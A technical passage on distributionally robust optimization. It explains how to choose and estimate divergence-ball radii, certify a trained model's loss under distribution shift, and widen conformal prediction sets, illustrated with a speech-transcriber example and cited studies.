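Sets that can include new inputs do not always give better results after training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) compared several methods on data from outside the training distribution. Relative to ordinary training, KL sets reduced the error by 36.1% and Wasserstein sets by 24.0%, even though the KL sets could not contain new inputs. The paper, which proposes a rival method, suggests that the Wasserstein sets did worse because the solvers were approximate and the worst cases were too extreme to be useful in training. Its comparison does not separate these two causes, so the smaller reduction may be due to the solver as much as the set.

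## Choosing and estimating the radius

KL radii of 0.003 and 0.165 nats can both be right for the same speech transcriber. The first accounts for sampling error in a test of 1,000 recordings, and the second is how far recordings from a new launch region diverge from the test data. If an engineer uses 0.003 for the launch, the bound on the expected loss is 0.033, but the loss in the new region turns out to be 0.083.

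### A radius for sampling error

Suppose the 1,000 test recordings consist of 900 with clear speech, 80 with background noise and 20 with unfamiliar accents. The true shares probably differ a little. Ben-Tal and colleagues choose the radius so that the ball around the observed shares contains the true shares in about 95% of samples.

Let p̂ be the observed share of a kind of recording, p its true share, n the number of recordings and m the number of kinds. For small differences, a smooth f-divergence is ½f″(1) times chi-squared, so

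(2n/f″(1)) · D_f ≈ n · Σ (p − p̂)²/p̂

The variance of an observed share is p(1 − p)/n, so each term on the right averages about 1 − p. For the three kinds these averages are 0.10, 0.92 and 0.98, and they add up to 2. The sum is m − 1 rather than m because the last share follows from the others. In large samples the right-hand side has the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of m − 1 squared independent standard Gaussian variables. (The divergence of the same name takes its name from this statistical test.) The radius is therefore

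ρ = (f″(1)/2n) × (the 95% point of that distribution)

With three kinds, the 95% point is 5.99. For 1,000 recordings, this gives matched radii of 0.0030 nats for KL, 0.0060 for chi-squared and 0.00075 for squared Hellinger. The radii shrink in proportion to 1/n because the average squared error of an observed share does.

The 95% is approximate and can be badly wrong when some kinds are rare. If a fourth kind has a true share of one in a thousand, 1,000 recordings have a 37% chance of containing none of it. Its observed share is then zero, and no KL ball around the observed shares contains the true ones, whatever its radius. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe a correction for small samples, but it adjusts only the mean and variance of the statistic, so it doesn't help when a kind is missing from the sample.

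Exchanging the arguments helps if the engineer knew to list the fourth kind. The reverse KL radius for four kinds is 0.0039, which allows the unseen kind a share of up to 0.39%. Jin and colleagues remark that this order may be more natural statistically, although robust optimisation more often uses the other order. The calibration is the same for both orders because the two divergences have the same limiting distribution.

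The radius also depends on how many categories the engineer sorts the data into. The 95% point of the chi-squared distribution rises from 5.99 for three categories to 30.1 for 20 and 66.3 for 50. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that a statistical model can prevent this growth. If demand for a product has 50 possible levels but follows a Poisson distribution with one unknown mean, there is one degree of freedom instead of 49, and the 95% point is 3.84. The ball is then much smaller at the same confidence, as long as demand is Poisson.

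### A single average needs a smaller ball

The engineer usually wants to know the expected loss, not the proportion of each kind of case. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) show in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* that a smaller radius is enough to estimate the expected loss alone.

The chi-squared formula, mean + √(ρV), explains why. To move the average loss by δ, the weights must have a chi-squared divergence of at least δ²/V. If δ is the error in the sample average, its variance is V/n, so n · δ²/V approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, however many kinds of recording there are. The chi-squared radius becomes 3.84/n and the bound mean + 1.96 × √(V/n), which is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval.

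| What the 95% refers to | 95% point or equivalent | Chi-squared radius for n = 1,000 | Upper bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three shares | 5.99 | 0.0060 | 0.0326 |
| Expected loss, both limits | 3.84 | 0.0038 | 0.0315 |
| Expected loss, upper limit only | 2.71 | 0.0027 | 0.0307 |

The last row uses the 90% point, because an upper limit can fail on only one side. (Duchi and colleagues scale their generators so that f″(1) = 2, so their radii have no factor of one half.)

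Even if the ball only reproduces a textbook interval, it has a computational advantage. The standard deviation of the loss need not be a convex function of the model's parameters even when the loss is, so adding it to the average loss can make training much harder. The worst-case expected loss over a ball stays convex. The results of Duchi and colleagues also cover the lowest expected loss that any model in a class can achieve, provided only one model achieves it, and data that are dependent over time, provided the dependence fades quickly.

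The method generalises an older one called empirical likelihood, which gives each recording a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The likelihood of the sample under these weights is their product, which is largest when every weight is 1/n. The reverse KL divergence of the weighted sample from the original is minus the average of log(nw). A reverse KL ball of radius 1.92/n therefore contains exactly those weightings whose likelihood is at least e^(−1.92), or 15%, of the maximum. The confidence interval for the expected loss consists of the values these weightings produce.

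An empirical likelihood interval never leaves the range of the data. With three failures in 1,000 tests, the usual Gaussian interval for the failure rate runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, while the empirical likelihood interval runs from 0.075% to 0.78%. With no failures, however, the empirical likelihood interval contains only zero.

Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested both radii on a newsvendor problem with a fixed order, a sample of 30 demands and 1,000 repetitions. When the radius used degrees of freedom equal to one less than the number of demand levels, the intervals contained the true expected loss 99.6% of the time with five levels and 100.0% with ten or more. When it used a single degree of freedom, they contained it 94% to 96% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

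The smaller ball contains the true distribution less than 95% of the time, and never does if demand is continuous. Lam's result shows that containing the true distribution, the usual justification for a confidence ball, is sufficient for the bound to hold but not necessary. Requiring this can make the bound much too conservative. With 20 demand levels, it makes the margin above the sample average about 2.8 times as wide as it needs to be.

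One degree of freedom is enough for a model the engineer fixed before looking at the data. If the bound has to hold for every candidate model at once, the radius must be bigger to cover the largest of their errors. Lam calibrates the radius from the distribution of that largest error.

### A radius that sets a rate

A fixed KL radius can also have a purely statistical meaning. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) consider every rule that predicts expected cost from a sample. They call it disappointment when the true expected cost exceeds the prediction. They look for the rule with the lowest predictions whose probability of disappointment falls like e^(−rn) as the sample size n grows, whatever the true distribution.

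For problems with finitely many outcomes, the only such rule is the worst case over all Q with KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r, where P̂ is the observed distribution. The proof uses Sanov's theorem, which is why P̂ comes first. Because the result does not depend on assuming a divergence ball at the start, it is an unusually strong argument for KL, although only for sampling error.

The radius r is a rate of decay, not a confidence level, and it does not shrink with n. For a probability of disappointment of about one in a million with 1,000 recordings, e^(−1,000r) = 10⁻⁶, so r = 0.0138 and the transcriber's predicted loss is 0.043. With 10,000 recordings and the same r, the margin stays about the same and the nominal probability falls to 10⁻⁶⁰. An engineer who prefers a narrower margin to such an extreme probability has to lower r in proportion to 1/n, which leads back to a shrinking radius. The rate also leaves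 out factors that grow more slowly than an exponential, so one in a million is only approximate.

### More test data and a fixed shift

For a real shift, more recordings from P improve only the estimate of the ball's centre. Suppose the engineer fixes the KL radius at 0.165 nats. With the observed shares, the worst-case expected loss is 0.087. The dual formula makes the sampling error of this bound easy to calculate. Once λ and η are fixed, the bound is a constant plus an average over the test recordings, so it has an ordinary standard error, here 0.0063. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the bound gives 0.098.

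With 100,000 recordings and the same shares, the result is 0.088. The allowance for sampling error almost disappears, but the increase from 0.027 to 0.087 that allows for the shift stays the same.

(For the 95% to be valid, the engineer should choose λ and η on separate recordings.)

Ben-Tal and colleagues suggest another way to combine the two allowances: put a second set, containing the plausible values of P, around the centre. The bound must then hold for every P in that set and every Q within the shift radius of P. Because the dual is linear in P, the same method handles the second set.

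Sampling error can shrink slowly with sample size n when the ball allows large increases in the probability of rare outcomes. For losses with a known maximum and a power divergence of order α, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error in the estimated worst-case loss falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, if α is at least 2, but only as n^(−(α − 1)/α) if α is between 1 and 2. In the least favourable case, halving the error takes about four times as much data at order 2, eight times at order 1.5 and about 2,000 times at order 1.1.

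### Where a shift radius can come from

The most direct way to estimate the radius is from past shifts. Suppose the company has launched the transcriber in four other regions and knows the mix of recordings in each.

| Past launch | Clear | Noise | Accents | KL from the test mix | Chi-squared | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.038 | 0.107 | 0.050 |
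| C | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.046 | 0.117 | 0.040 |
| D | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.122 | 0.458 | 0.076 |

Setting the radius to the largest past divergence, 0.122 nats, gives a worst-case loss of 0.077. The new region, with a divergence of 0.165 nats and a loss of 0.083, would have exceeded that bound. If all five launches are equally likely to be the furthest from the test mix, the next one has a one in five chance of exceeding the previous four. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 past launches, which few companies have. Cauchois and colleagues build a formal procedure on the same idea.

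Historical data can also give several radii at once. We might require the new region to satisfy both KL ≤ 0.122 and chi-squared ≤ 0.458. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the dual still works for such an intersection, with one multiplier for each divergence. The extra limit matters most for rare failures. Under the KL limit alone, the probability of a one-in-a-million failure can rise to 1.4%, but adding the chi-squared limit caps it at 0.068%.

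If there is no history, the engineer can start from the smallest group that the bound should cover. A group that makes up a share s of the test data lies log(1/s) nats from P in KL and 1/s − 1 in chi-squared, and satisfies a ratio cap of 1/s. For a tenth of the data, the KL radius is 2.30 nats, the chi-squared radius is 9 and the cap is 10. The worst tenth of the recordings has an average loss of 0.18, which is also the worst case under the cap. The worst case is 0.24 in the chi-squared ball and 0.37 in the KL ball. The cap is the better choice for this purpose because both balls also contain distributions that concentrate on fewer recordings.

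Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose the divergence and radius an open question, but they offer two heuristics for training. The first uses differences within the training data as a stand-in for future shifts. They sort the examples by the value to be predicted, split them into five equal groups, and hold out a fifth of each group. They then train one model for each combination of divergence order and radius, and keep the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-out group.

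In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a tenth of them from a hidden minority, the method improved predictions for the minority and reduced average performance very little. In a second simulation, where groups ranged continuously from common to rare, it balanced average and minority performance but was somewhat conservative.

The second heuristic needs a small extra dataset from a group on which the model does worse than average. Duchi and Namkoong took 100 examples from the middle of the continuum and kept the model that did best on them. That model also did well on the group at the rare end, which never appeared in training, and lost little average performance.

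Both heuristics are more convincing as ways to select a model than as ways to select a radius. The chosen ρ is the setting that trained the best model, and it need not be close to the distance to any real population. The simulations also favor the method, because the hidden groups differed in how the predicted value depended on the inputs, and sorting by that value can partly separate the groups.

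Gotoh and colleagues would choose the radius by training a model at each of several radii and plotting its average loss under P against its sensitivity, which is how fast the worst-case loss rises for very small shifts. For smooth divergences, the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss. Suppose a small radius lowers the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.060 and raises the average loss from 0.0270 to 0.0275, while a much larger radius lowers the standard deviation to 0.057 and raises the average loss to 0.036. The small radius looks like the better choice because it achieves most of the reduction in standard deviation with a much smaller increase in average loss.

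They object to confidence levels such as 95% because these ignore the loss, and they cite examples where such levels led to poor results on new data. They also object to cross-validation because it considers only average performance and is likely to give too little robustness. Their plot avoids both problems, but it doesn't account for how much the data will shift after launch. Two companies with the same transcriber and test data would get identical plots, even if one planned to launch nearby and the other on another continent. The plot can show that more robustness would reduce average performance only slightly, but it can't show how much robustness either company needs.

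### How large a shift breaks a conclusion

Another approach avoids choosing a radius in advance. The engineer states a conclusion, such as "the expected loss is below 0.05", and calculates the smallest shift that makes it false. By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, the smallest KL divergence at which the expected loss reaches a threshold c above the test average is

maximum over x ≥ 0 of: x · c − log E_P[e^(xℓ)]

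For the transcriber with c = 0.05, the maximum is at x = 2.52 and the break-even distance is 0.034 nats. In the table of past launches, B, C and D were all further away than this, so shifts of that size are plausible and the conclusion is fragile.

A shift smaller than the break-even distance cannot overturn the conclusion, but a larger one does not necessarily overturn it. Launch C lies 0.046 nats from the test mix, beyond the break-even distance, but its expected loss was only 0.040 because most of its shift went to background noise.

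*The s-value* (2021) applies this idea to statistical findings, such as an estimated effect. It finds the smallest KL shift that brings the estimate to zero and converts that distance into an index, e^(−KL), between 0 and 1. An index near 1 means a tiny shift can remove the effect, and an index of 0 means no shift on the same support can. For the transcriber's threshold of 0.05, the same conversion gives 0.97.

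A single index does not show which kind of shift is dangerous, so *The s-value* also defines indices for individual variables. Each allows the distribution of one variable to change while the conditional distribution of everything else given that variable stays fixed. Suppose the expected loss is 0.025 on phones and 0.029 on laptops. No change in the mix of devices can then raise the overall expected loss to 0.05, so the index for devices is 0, while the index for kinds of recording is still 0.97. This helps an engineer decide what to monitor after the launch. However, the guarantee is narrower, because it no longer holds if laptops in the new region also have worse microphones.

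Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022), use the break-even distance to compare system designs. They show that this distance is harder to estimate when the tolerated deterioration is large, because it then depends on the rarest losses. The error can be dangerous, because the estimated distance is infinite if the threshold is higher than every loss in the test sample, even when losses above the threshold can occur.

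### Estimating a divergence from two samples

A break-even distance means little without measured shifts to compare it with. So far, the mixes in past launches were known exactly, but in practice the engineer has to estimate the divergence from two samples. With only a few kinds of recording, the obvious method is to put the observed shares into the definition of KL. If 1,000 recordings from the new region split into 720, 160 and 120, the estimated KL is 0.165 nats.

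The standard error of this estimate is approximately

√(Var_Q(log L)/n_Q + Var_P(L)/n_P)

where n_Q and n_P are the sample sizes. Here the two variances are 0.471 and 0.616, so the standard error is 0.033 and a 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.23. That is a wide range for 2,000 recordings. The second variance is the chi-squared divergence, so the estimate gets worse quickly when an outcome is rare in the old data and common in the new.

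Sorting the recordings into more kinds biases the estimated KL upward. When nothing has changed, two samples of size n sorted into m kinds differ by chance, and the estimate averages about (m − 1)/n. With 1,000 recordings in each sample and 50 equally common kinds, this is about 0.05 nats, more than the real shift in launch C. With 200 kinds, there is a nearly three in four chance that some kind appears in the new sample but not in the old one, which makes the estimate infinite. Using fewer kinds avoids this but can hide real differences.

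For continuous data, distances between neighbours can replace counts. For each new recording, let r be the distance to the nearest other new recording and s the distance to the nearest old one. If old recordings are scarce in that area, s is larger than r. In d dimensions a density falls roughly as the distance to the power −d, so with samples of equal size the estimate is

KL ≈ average over new recordings of: d · log(s/r)

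The factor d is a problem because it multiplies any error in the distances along with the estimate. If s is typically twice r, the estimate is 0.69 nats with one feature and 6.9 nats with ten. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance between recordings.

For more complicated data, the likelihood ratio can be estimated with a classifier trained to tell old recordings from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a recording probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). For an unfamiliar accent, the correct probability is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.02) = 0.857, which gives L = 6. Averaging the logarithm of the estimated ratio over new recordings estimates KL, but an overconfident classifier can make this estimate too high.

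Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, in *Estimating Divergence Functionals and the Likelihood Ratio by Convex Risk Minimization* (2010), base their estimator on a bound that prevents this. By the definition of the convex conjugate, f(t) ≥ st − f*(s) for every s. Put L in place of t, let s be any function g of the outcome, and average under P:

D_f(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[g] − E_P[f*(g)]

The right-hand side contains only two averages, and the engineer can estimate each from a sample. For KL, replacing g with g + 1 gives

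KL(Q‖P) ≥ 1 + E_Q[g] − E_P[e^g]

with equality when g = log L. Any classifier supplies a g, and training can make the right-hand side as large as possible. The table compares three classifiers, ignoring sampling error.

| Classifier | Estimated L for clear, noise, accents | Average log L under Q | Variational bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.8, 2, 6 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Cannot tell noise from accents | 0.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
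| Overconfident about accents | 0.8, 2, 10 | 0.227 | 0.147 |

The variational bound never exceeds the true divergence of 0.165, so it helps prove that the data have changed, but choosing a radius requires an upper bound. An engineer who uses 0.128 from the second classifier gets a worst-case loss of 0.078, but the transcriber's real loss in the new region is 0.083. The guarantee fails because the classifier was poor, and the engineer cannot tell that from its output.

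The engineer can also underestimate the divergence by measuring only part of the data. Comparing a few summary features, the output of one layer of a neural network, or recordings without transcripts gives at most the full divergence. By the chain rule, leaving out the transcripts omits the change in the correct answers given the inputs, which may be the change that harms performance.

### What a sample cannot certify

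There is a limit to how far better classifiers can raise the lower bound. McAllester and Stratos prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that a high-confidence lower bound on KL that holds for all distributions cannot be much larger than log n, where n is the number of samples.

To see why, suppose the old and new recordings look completely different, so the divergence seems enormous. The n old recordings could still have come from a distribution P′ that produces a recording of the new type one time in n and otherwise behaves like P. There is about a 37% chance that n draws from P′ include none of the new type, in which case they are indistinguishable from draws from P. But Q is at most n times as likely as P′ to produce any outcome, so KL(Q‖P′) is at most log n. A method that reports a lower bound above log n whenever the samples look this different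 is therefore wrong at least that often when the old data come from P′, while a 95% bound may be wrong at most 5% of the time.

With 1,000 samples the limit is about 6.9 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. A new factory lamp can produce a divergence of 50 nats even after adding noise of 20 grey levels to the images, and certifying that value would take more than 10²¹ photographs. An engineer can claim such a value only by assuming a model, such as Gaussian noise. The limit hardly affects the radii that give useful bounds, since most of them are below 1 nat.

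The upper bound is the main difficulty, because no method, however good its estimator, can take a sample from each distribution and reliably return a finite upper bound on KL(Q‖P) for all distributions. Suppose we had such a method and altered Q so that one recording in a million is in a language that never occurs under P. The true divergence would then be infinite, but 1,000 recordings from the altered Q would have a 99.9% chance of containing none in that language, in which case the method would return the same finite bound as before.

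An upper bound needs assumptions that limit what the samples might have missed. If only the mix of three known kinds has changed, the counts give an approximate 95% upper limit of 0.165 + 1.645 × 0.033 = 0.22 nats, and the worst-case loss rises from 0.087 to 0.099. This guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption that only the mix has changed.

If the new recordings have transcripts, the engineer can measure the loss directly instead of estimating a divergence. A thousand recordings from the new region give an expected loss of 0.083, with a margin of about 0.01. This is more precise than any bound from a ball and needs no assumption about the form of the shift. Measured divergences are more useful as a record of how far past populations have moved, but someone still has to judge from that record how far the next one might move.

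## Guarantees for a model that is already trained

An engineer who has chosen a radius may be unable to retrain the model, for example because it is a large network from another company that returns only answers. Two methods can still give a guarantee using the model's results on test data. One bounds the average loss or failure rate in use. The other widens the model's stated uncertainty without correcting its errors, giving a set of possible answers that contains the right one often enough after a shift.

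### A bound from three numbers

The Hellinger certificate of Weber and colleagues works for any model and requires only the mean and variance of the loss under P and the largest possible loss, M. An engineer with a complete list of test losses could instead solve the dual for a Hellinger ball, which would give a bound at least as tight. But the certificate is a formula, so it needs no search.

Let g = M − ℓ be the amount by which the loss ℓ falls short of its maximum M. Under P, g has mean m = M − E_P[ℓ] and the same variance V as the loss. A lower bound on the mean of g under Q gives an upper bound on the expected loss under Q.

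The proof represents P and Q as vectors whose entries are the square roots of their probabilities, √p and √q. Both vectors have length 1 because their squared entries sum to 1. Their inner product, Σ√(pq), is 1 minus the squared Hellinger distance, so it is at least 1 − ρ inside a ball of radius ρ. A third vector has entries g√p. Its inner product with the vector for P is m, and its inner product with the vector for Q is x = Σ g√(pq), which is unknown.

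The table of all inner products among a set of vectors is their Gram matrix. Its determinant is the square of the volume that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative. Here the determinant is a quadratic in x that opens downwards, which means that x must lie between the two roots. The lower root gives

x ≥ (1 − ρ)m − √(ρ(2 − ρ)V)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, x² is at most m · E_Q[g]. Putting the two together gives the certificate:

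worst-case expected loss ≤ M − [(1 − ρ)m − √(ρ(2 − ρ)V)]² / m

(Weber and colleagues measure the radius in Hellinger distance, so their radius is the square root of the ρ used here.)

The last step squares the lower limit on x, which is valid only if that limit is not negative. The largest radius is therefore

ρ = 1 − 1/√(1 + m²/V)

At that radius the certificate has already risen to M, so a larger radius would only repeat what the engineer knew from the start.

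For the transcriber with losses of 0, 1 and 10, the mean is 0.19, the variance is 1.054 and M is 10. A squared Hellinger radius of 0.025, which matches 0.1 nats, gives a certificate of 1.11. The exact worst case is 1.10, so using only these three numbers makes the bound only slightly looser here. The certificate depends heavily on M, however. If the largest possible loss were 100, the same test results would give a certificate of 5.56. This is because a Hellinger ball of this radius allows almost 5% of the probability to move to inputs that the test never produced, and the certificate must cover the case where they all have the maximum loss.

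For a failure rate p, M is 1 and the variance is p(1 − p). The certificate becomes

p + 2(1 − ρ)√(ρ(2 − ρ)p(1 − p)) + ρ(2 − ρ)(1 − 2p)

This also solves the two-outcome equation for squared Hellinger, so the certificate is the exact worst case for failure rates. It reaches 100% at ρ = 1 − √p.

| Squared Hellinger radius | Certificate from a 1% failure rate | Certificate from a 15% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
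| 0.001 | 2.1% | 18.3% |
| 0.01 | 5.7% | 26.4% |
| 0.05 | 16.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.1 | 27.4% | 56.3% |

These figures are valid only if the engineer knows the exact mean and variance under P. With n test examples, Weber and colleagues replace both with upper limits that hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. The limit on the mean is the sample mean plus M√(log(2/δ)/2n), and the limit on the standard deviation is the sample standard deviation plus M√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 1)). For a measured failure rate of 15%, a radius of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the certificate rises from 26.4% to 28.8% with 10,000 examples and to 31.8% with 2,000.

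The engineer can avoid part of that increase by using a single upper limit on the failure rate in the formula, because the rate determines the variance. With 10,000 examples, that limit is 15.8% and the certificate is 27.4%. Weber and colleagues mention sharper limits as future work.

### Certificates for image and language models

Weber and colleagues calculated certificates at 99% confidence for EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They did the same for two language models, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on 10,000 examples from SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They believe the ImageNet certificate is the first informative one for a problem of that size. This is credible, because the earlier methods they list had reached only MNIST, a set of small handwritten digit images. However, the certificate depends on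 the model only through three numbers, so the size of the network makes no difference to the calculation.

They also tested how close the certified limits are to measured errors. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for Yelp, they generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes. Some changes made classes rarer, some removed them, and others added classes the model had never seen. The measured errors stayed clearly within the certified limits.

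A small example shows why the gap arises. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of images from ten equally common classes. Removing one class produces a squared Hellinger distance of 0.051, and so does replacing a random tenth of the images with images from a new class. The error rate can rise to at most 11% in the first case, and it rises to 19% in the second if the classifier gets every new image wrong. The certificate is higher, at 36% for both, because it also covers changes within each class, such as a switch to the hardest photographs of cats, which neither shift involves.

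In another experiment, the certificate was much closer to the true error rate. The training images showed the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, so the classifier learned to go by colour and made no mistakes. It failed on new images with the colours reversed. If a share s of the images in use has reversed colours, the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − √(1 − s). For a classifier that is perfect on the old images and always wrong on the new ones, the certificate and the true error rate both equal s, though few real shifts are this simple.

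Weber and colleagues compared their method with two Wasserstein certificates on an artificial problem with two features, where the shift moves every point by the same vector. Both Wasserstein certificates became looser as the network grew wider or deeper, and one of them soon became useless. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed, because it depends only on the losses. But the problem suits the Hellinger certificate, because each feature has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so moving the points a distance of 1 gives a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.12. With thousands of features, small movements in each can add up to a Hellinger distance close to 1, as with the factory's new lamp, and the certificate is then useless.

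The certificate can also bound the drop in a model's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If the distributions of positives and negatives each shift by at most ρ, the distribution of positive-negative pairs shifts by at most ρ(2 − ρ), so the same argument gives a lower bound on the AUC.

These guarantees assume that Q lies inside the ball. It is enough for the distribution of losses to stay within ρ, and a change in the images that doesn't affect the model's mistakes may barely change the losses. But measuring the losses requires labeled data from the new setting. Weber and colleagues regard estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem.

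### Prediction sets instead of single answers

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, called the coverage. It uses a score that measures how badly an answer fits an input, such as the negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gives the answer, or the size of the error in a numerical prediction.

Suppose the engineer has 999 validation examples with known answers, none from the training data. They calculate the score of each correct answer and use the 950th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

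If the new example comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores. It is among the lowest 950 with probability 95%, so the set contains the correct answer 95% of the time. This holds for any model, although a poor one produces large sets. The 95% is an average over inputs, so coverage can be much lower for a particular kind of input.

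After a shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Cauchois and colleagues demonstrated this with random forests on nine public regression datasets, reweighting the test examples along the direction in which the inputs already varied most. Even with small shifts, intervals built for 95% coverage often had lower coverage, in some cases much lower.

### A worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile

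A miss, where the set leaves out the correct answer, is a failure with a measured rate of 5%. The two-outcome equation therefore gives the highest miss rate in a divergence ball. For the generator ½(t − 1)² and a radius r, coverage of β under P can fall to

β − √(2rβ(1 − β))

With β = 0.95 and r = 0.1, this is 0.95 − √0.0095 = 0.853, or about 85%. (Cauchois and colleagues print the formula beside (t − 1)², for which the same radius lowers coverage only to 88%.)

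To restore 95% coverage, the engineer solves β − √(0.2β(1 − β)) = 0.95 for β, the share of validation scores that the threshold must cover. The solution is β = 0.991, so the engineer uses the 99.1st percentile of the scores instead of the 95th and changes nothing else. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this threshold equals the largest 95th percentile of any distribution in the ball. The percentile level depends on the divergence, the radius and the target coverage, but not on the scores, so the same level works for every model.

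The table uses matched radii. Its last column shows how wide an interval becomes if the model's errors are Gaussian under P.

| Set | Lowest coverage of a 95% set | Percentile that restores 95% | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95% | 95 | 1.96 |
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | 85.3% | 99.1 | 2.63 |
| KL, 0.1 | 82.7% | 99.7 | 3.00 |
| Squared Hellinger, 0.025 | 81.1% | 99.9998 | 4.75 |

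The second column hardly varies, while the third ranges from about one miss in a hundred to one in half a million. Estimating the last percentile would take roughly half a million validation examples. Cauchois and colleagues require f(t)/t to grow without limit, which excludes squared Hellinger and total variation.

The validation sample is finite, so its 99.1st percentile is only an estimate. With 1,000 scores and the chi-squared ball, the theorem guarantees 94.9% coverage, and using a slightly higher percentile raises the guarantee to 95%. If the shift is larger than the radius, the guaranteed coverage declines gradually.

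Cauchois and colleagues tested nine regression datasets with the radius set to 0.01, about the median chi-squared divergence of the shifts in those datasets. Average coverage rose above 95% on five datasets where the standard method had failed. But the reported divergences for those five were 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65, all larger than the radius, so the guarantee for that radius did not apply. At a divergence of 3.65, the theorem guarantees at most about 63% coverage. The wider intervals worked because the actual shifts were much milder than the worst possible shifts at the same divergence.

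### Looking for the radius in the validation data

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius by looking for regions of the validation data where the prediction sets have low coverage. They choose random directions in the input space. Along each direction they consider slabs, which contain all inputs between two parallel boundaries, and keep those with at least a minimum share of the examples, such as a third. They then raise the threshold until, for 95% of the directions, even the slab with the lowest coverage reaches the target. Their estimate is the radius whose worst-case quantile equals that threshold.

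A faster version splits the validation data in two. It fits a linear regression of the score on the inputs in the first half to find one direction in which the scores tend to rise, then searches for a threshold along only that direction in the second half. This works well if, for example, a model's errors grow steadily with a patient's age. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, this method finds the worst direction, and otherwise offer it as a heuristic.

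The threshold determines the sets, and the method computes the radius afterwards to describe the other shifts under which the same sets would remain valid. This is less conservative than choosing the radius from the inputs. A slab with a third of the data is at a chi-squared divergence of 2 from P, and a ball of that radius requires a threshold at the 99.9th percentile. The search usually stops at a lower threshold, because it raises the threshold only as far as the scores in the slabs require.

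The guarantee assumes that future data will be no harder than the hardest large region of the old data. An analyst can find such regions with the validation set but cannot use it to tell whether the next shift will stay within them.

### Coverage on re-collected photographs

Recht and co-authors built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still dropped, by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet. These sets provide a real shift that was not designed to suit a particular method.

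Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on 70% of each original dataset, used the rest for validation and repeated this for 20 random splits. They then measured coverage on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

| New test set | Intended coverage | Coverage of standard sets | Smallest chi-squared shift that explains the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 88% | 0.10 |
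| ImageNet | 90% | 80% | 0.11 |

The last column is calculated from the two-outcome equation. For CIFAR-10, misses rose from 5% to 12%, which gives 0.07²/(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10. The true divergence could be far larger, but guaranteeing the intended coverage requires a ball of at least this size. The smallest such ball requires using the 98.7th percentile for CIFAR-10 and the 96.3rd for ImageNet.

The robust sets had higher coverage than the standard ones, whether the radius came from random directions, from regression or from a classifier that separates high scores from low ones. Cauchois and colleagues describe the robust sets as not substantially larger. The agreement among the three methods is encouraging because each searches for a shift along some direction in the inputs, and the re-collected photographs probably did not change in that way. However, the photographs are new samples from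 nearly the same source, and a classifier moved to a different hospital or country may face a much larger change.

### Separating the inputs from the answers

A ball around the joint distribution of inputs and answers uses one radius to cover changes in both. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) argues that this is often far too conservative, because once the model is in use, the engineer can see the new inputs and estimate how their distribution has changed. Only the change in the correct answers for a given input remains unknown.

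They estimate a likelihood ratio for each input, using the classifier method from the previous section, and weight the validation scores by these ratios so that the old examples resemble the new inputs. They then take a stricter percentile of the weighted scores, as in the method of Cauchois and colleagues, but with a ball that covers only the change in the answers given the input.

The simulation has 50 features, two of which shift by equal amounts. Large errors also become 1.59 times as common, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.01 nats for the answers given the inputs. By the chain rule, the radius of a joint ball must be the sum of this divergence and that of the inputs. The percentiles required for the target of 90% coverage then follow from the two-outcome equation.

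| Shift in each of two inputs, in standard deviations | KL of the inputs | Joint radius | Percentile for the joint ball | Percentile for the answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 94.9 | 93.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 99.994 | 93.7 |

A sample of 1,000 validation scores is too small to give a usable 99.994th percentile. Ai and Ren report that the joint method often returned infinitely long intervals. Standard conformal prediction and a version that only reweights the inputs both had coverage below 90%, while the combined method came very close to 90% when its radius was correct.

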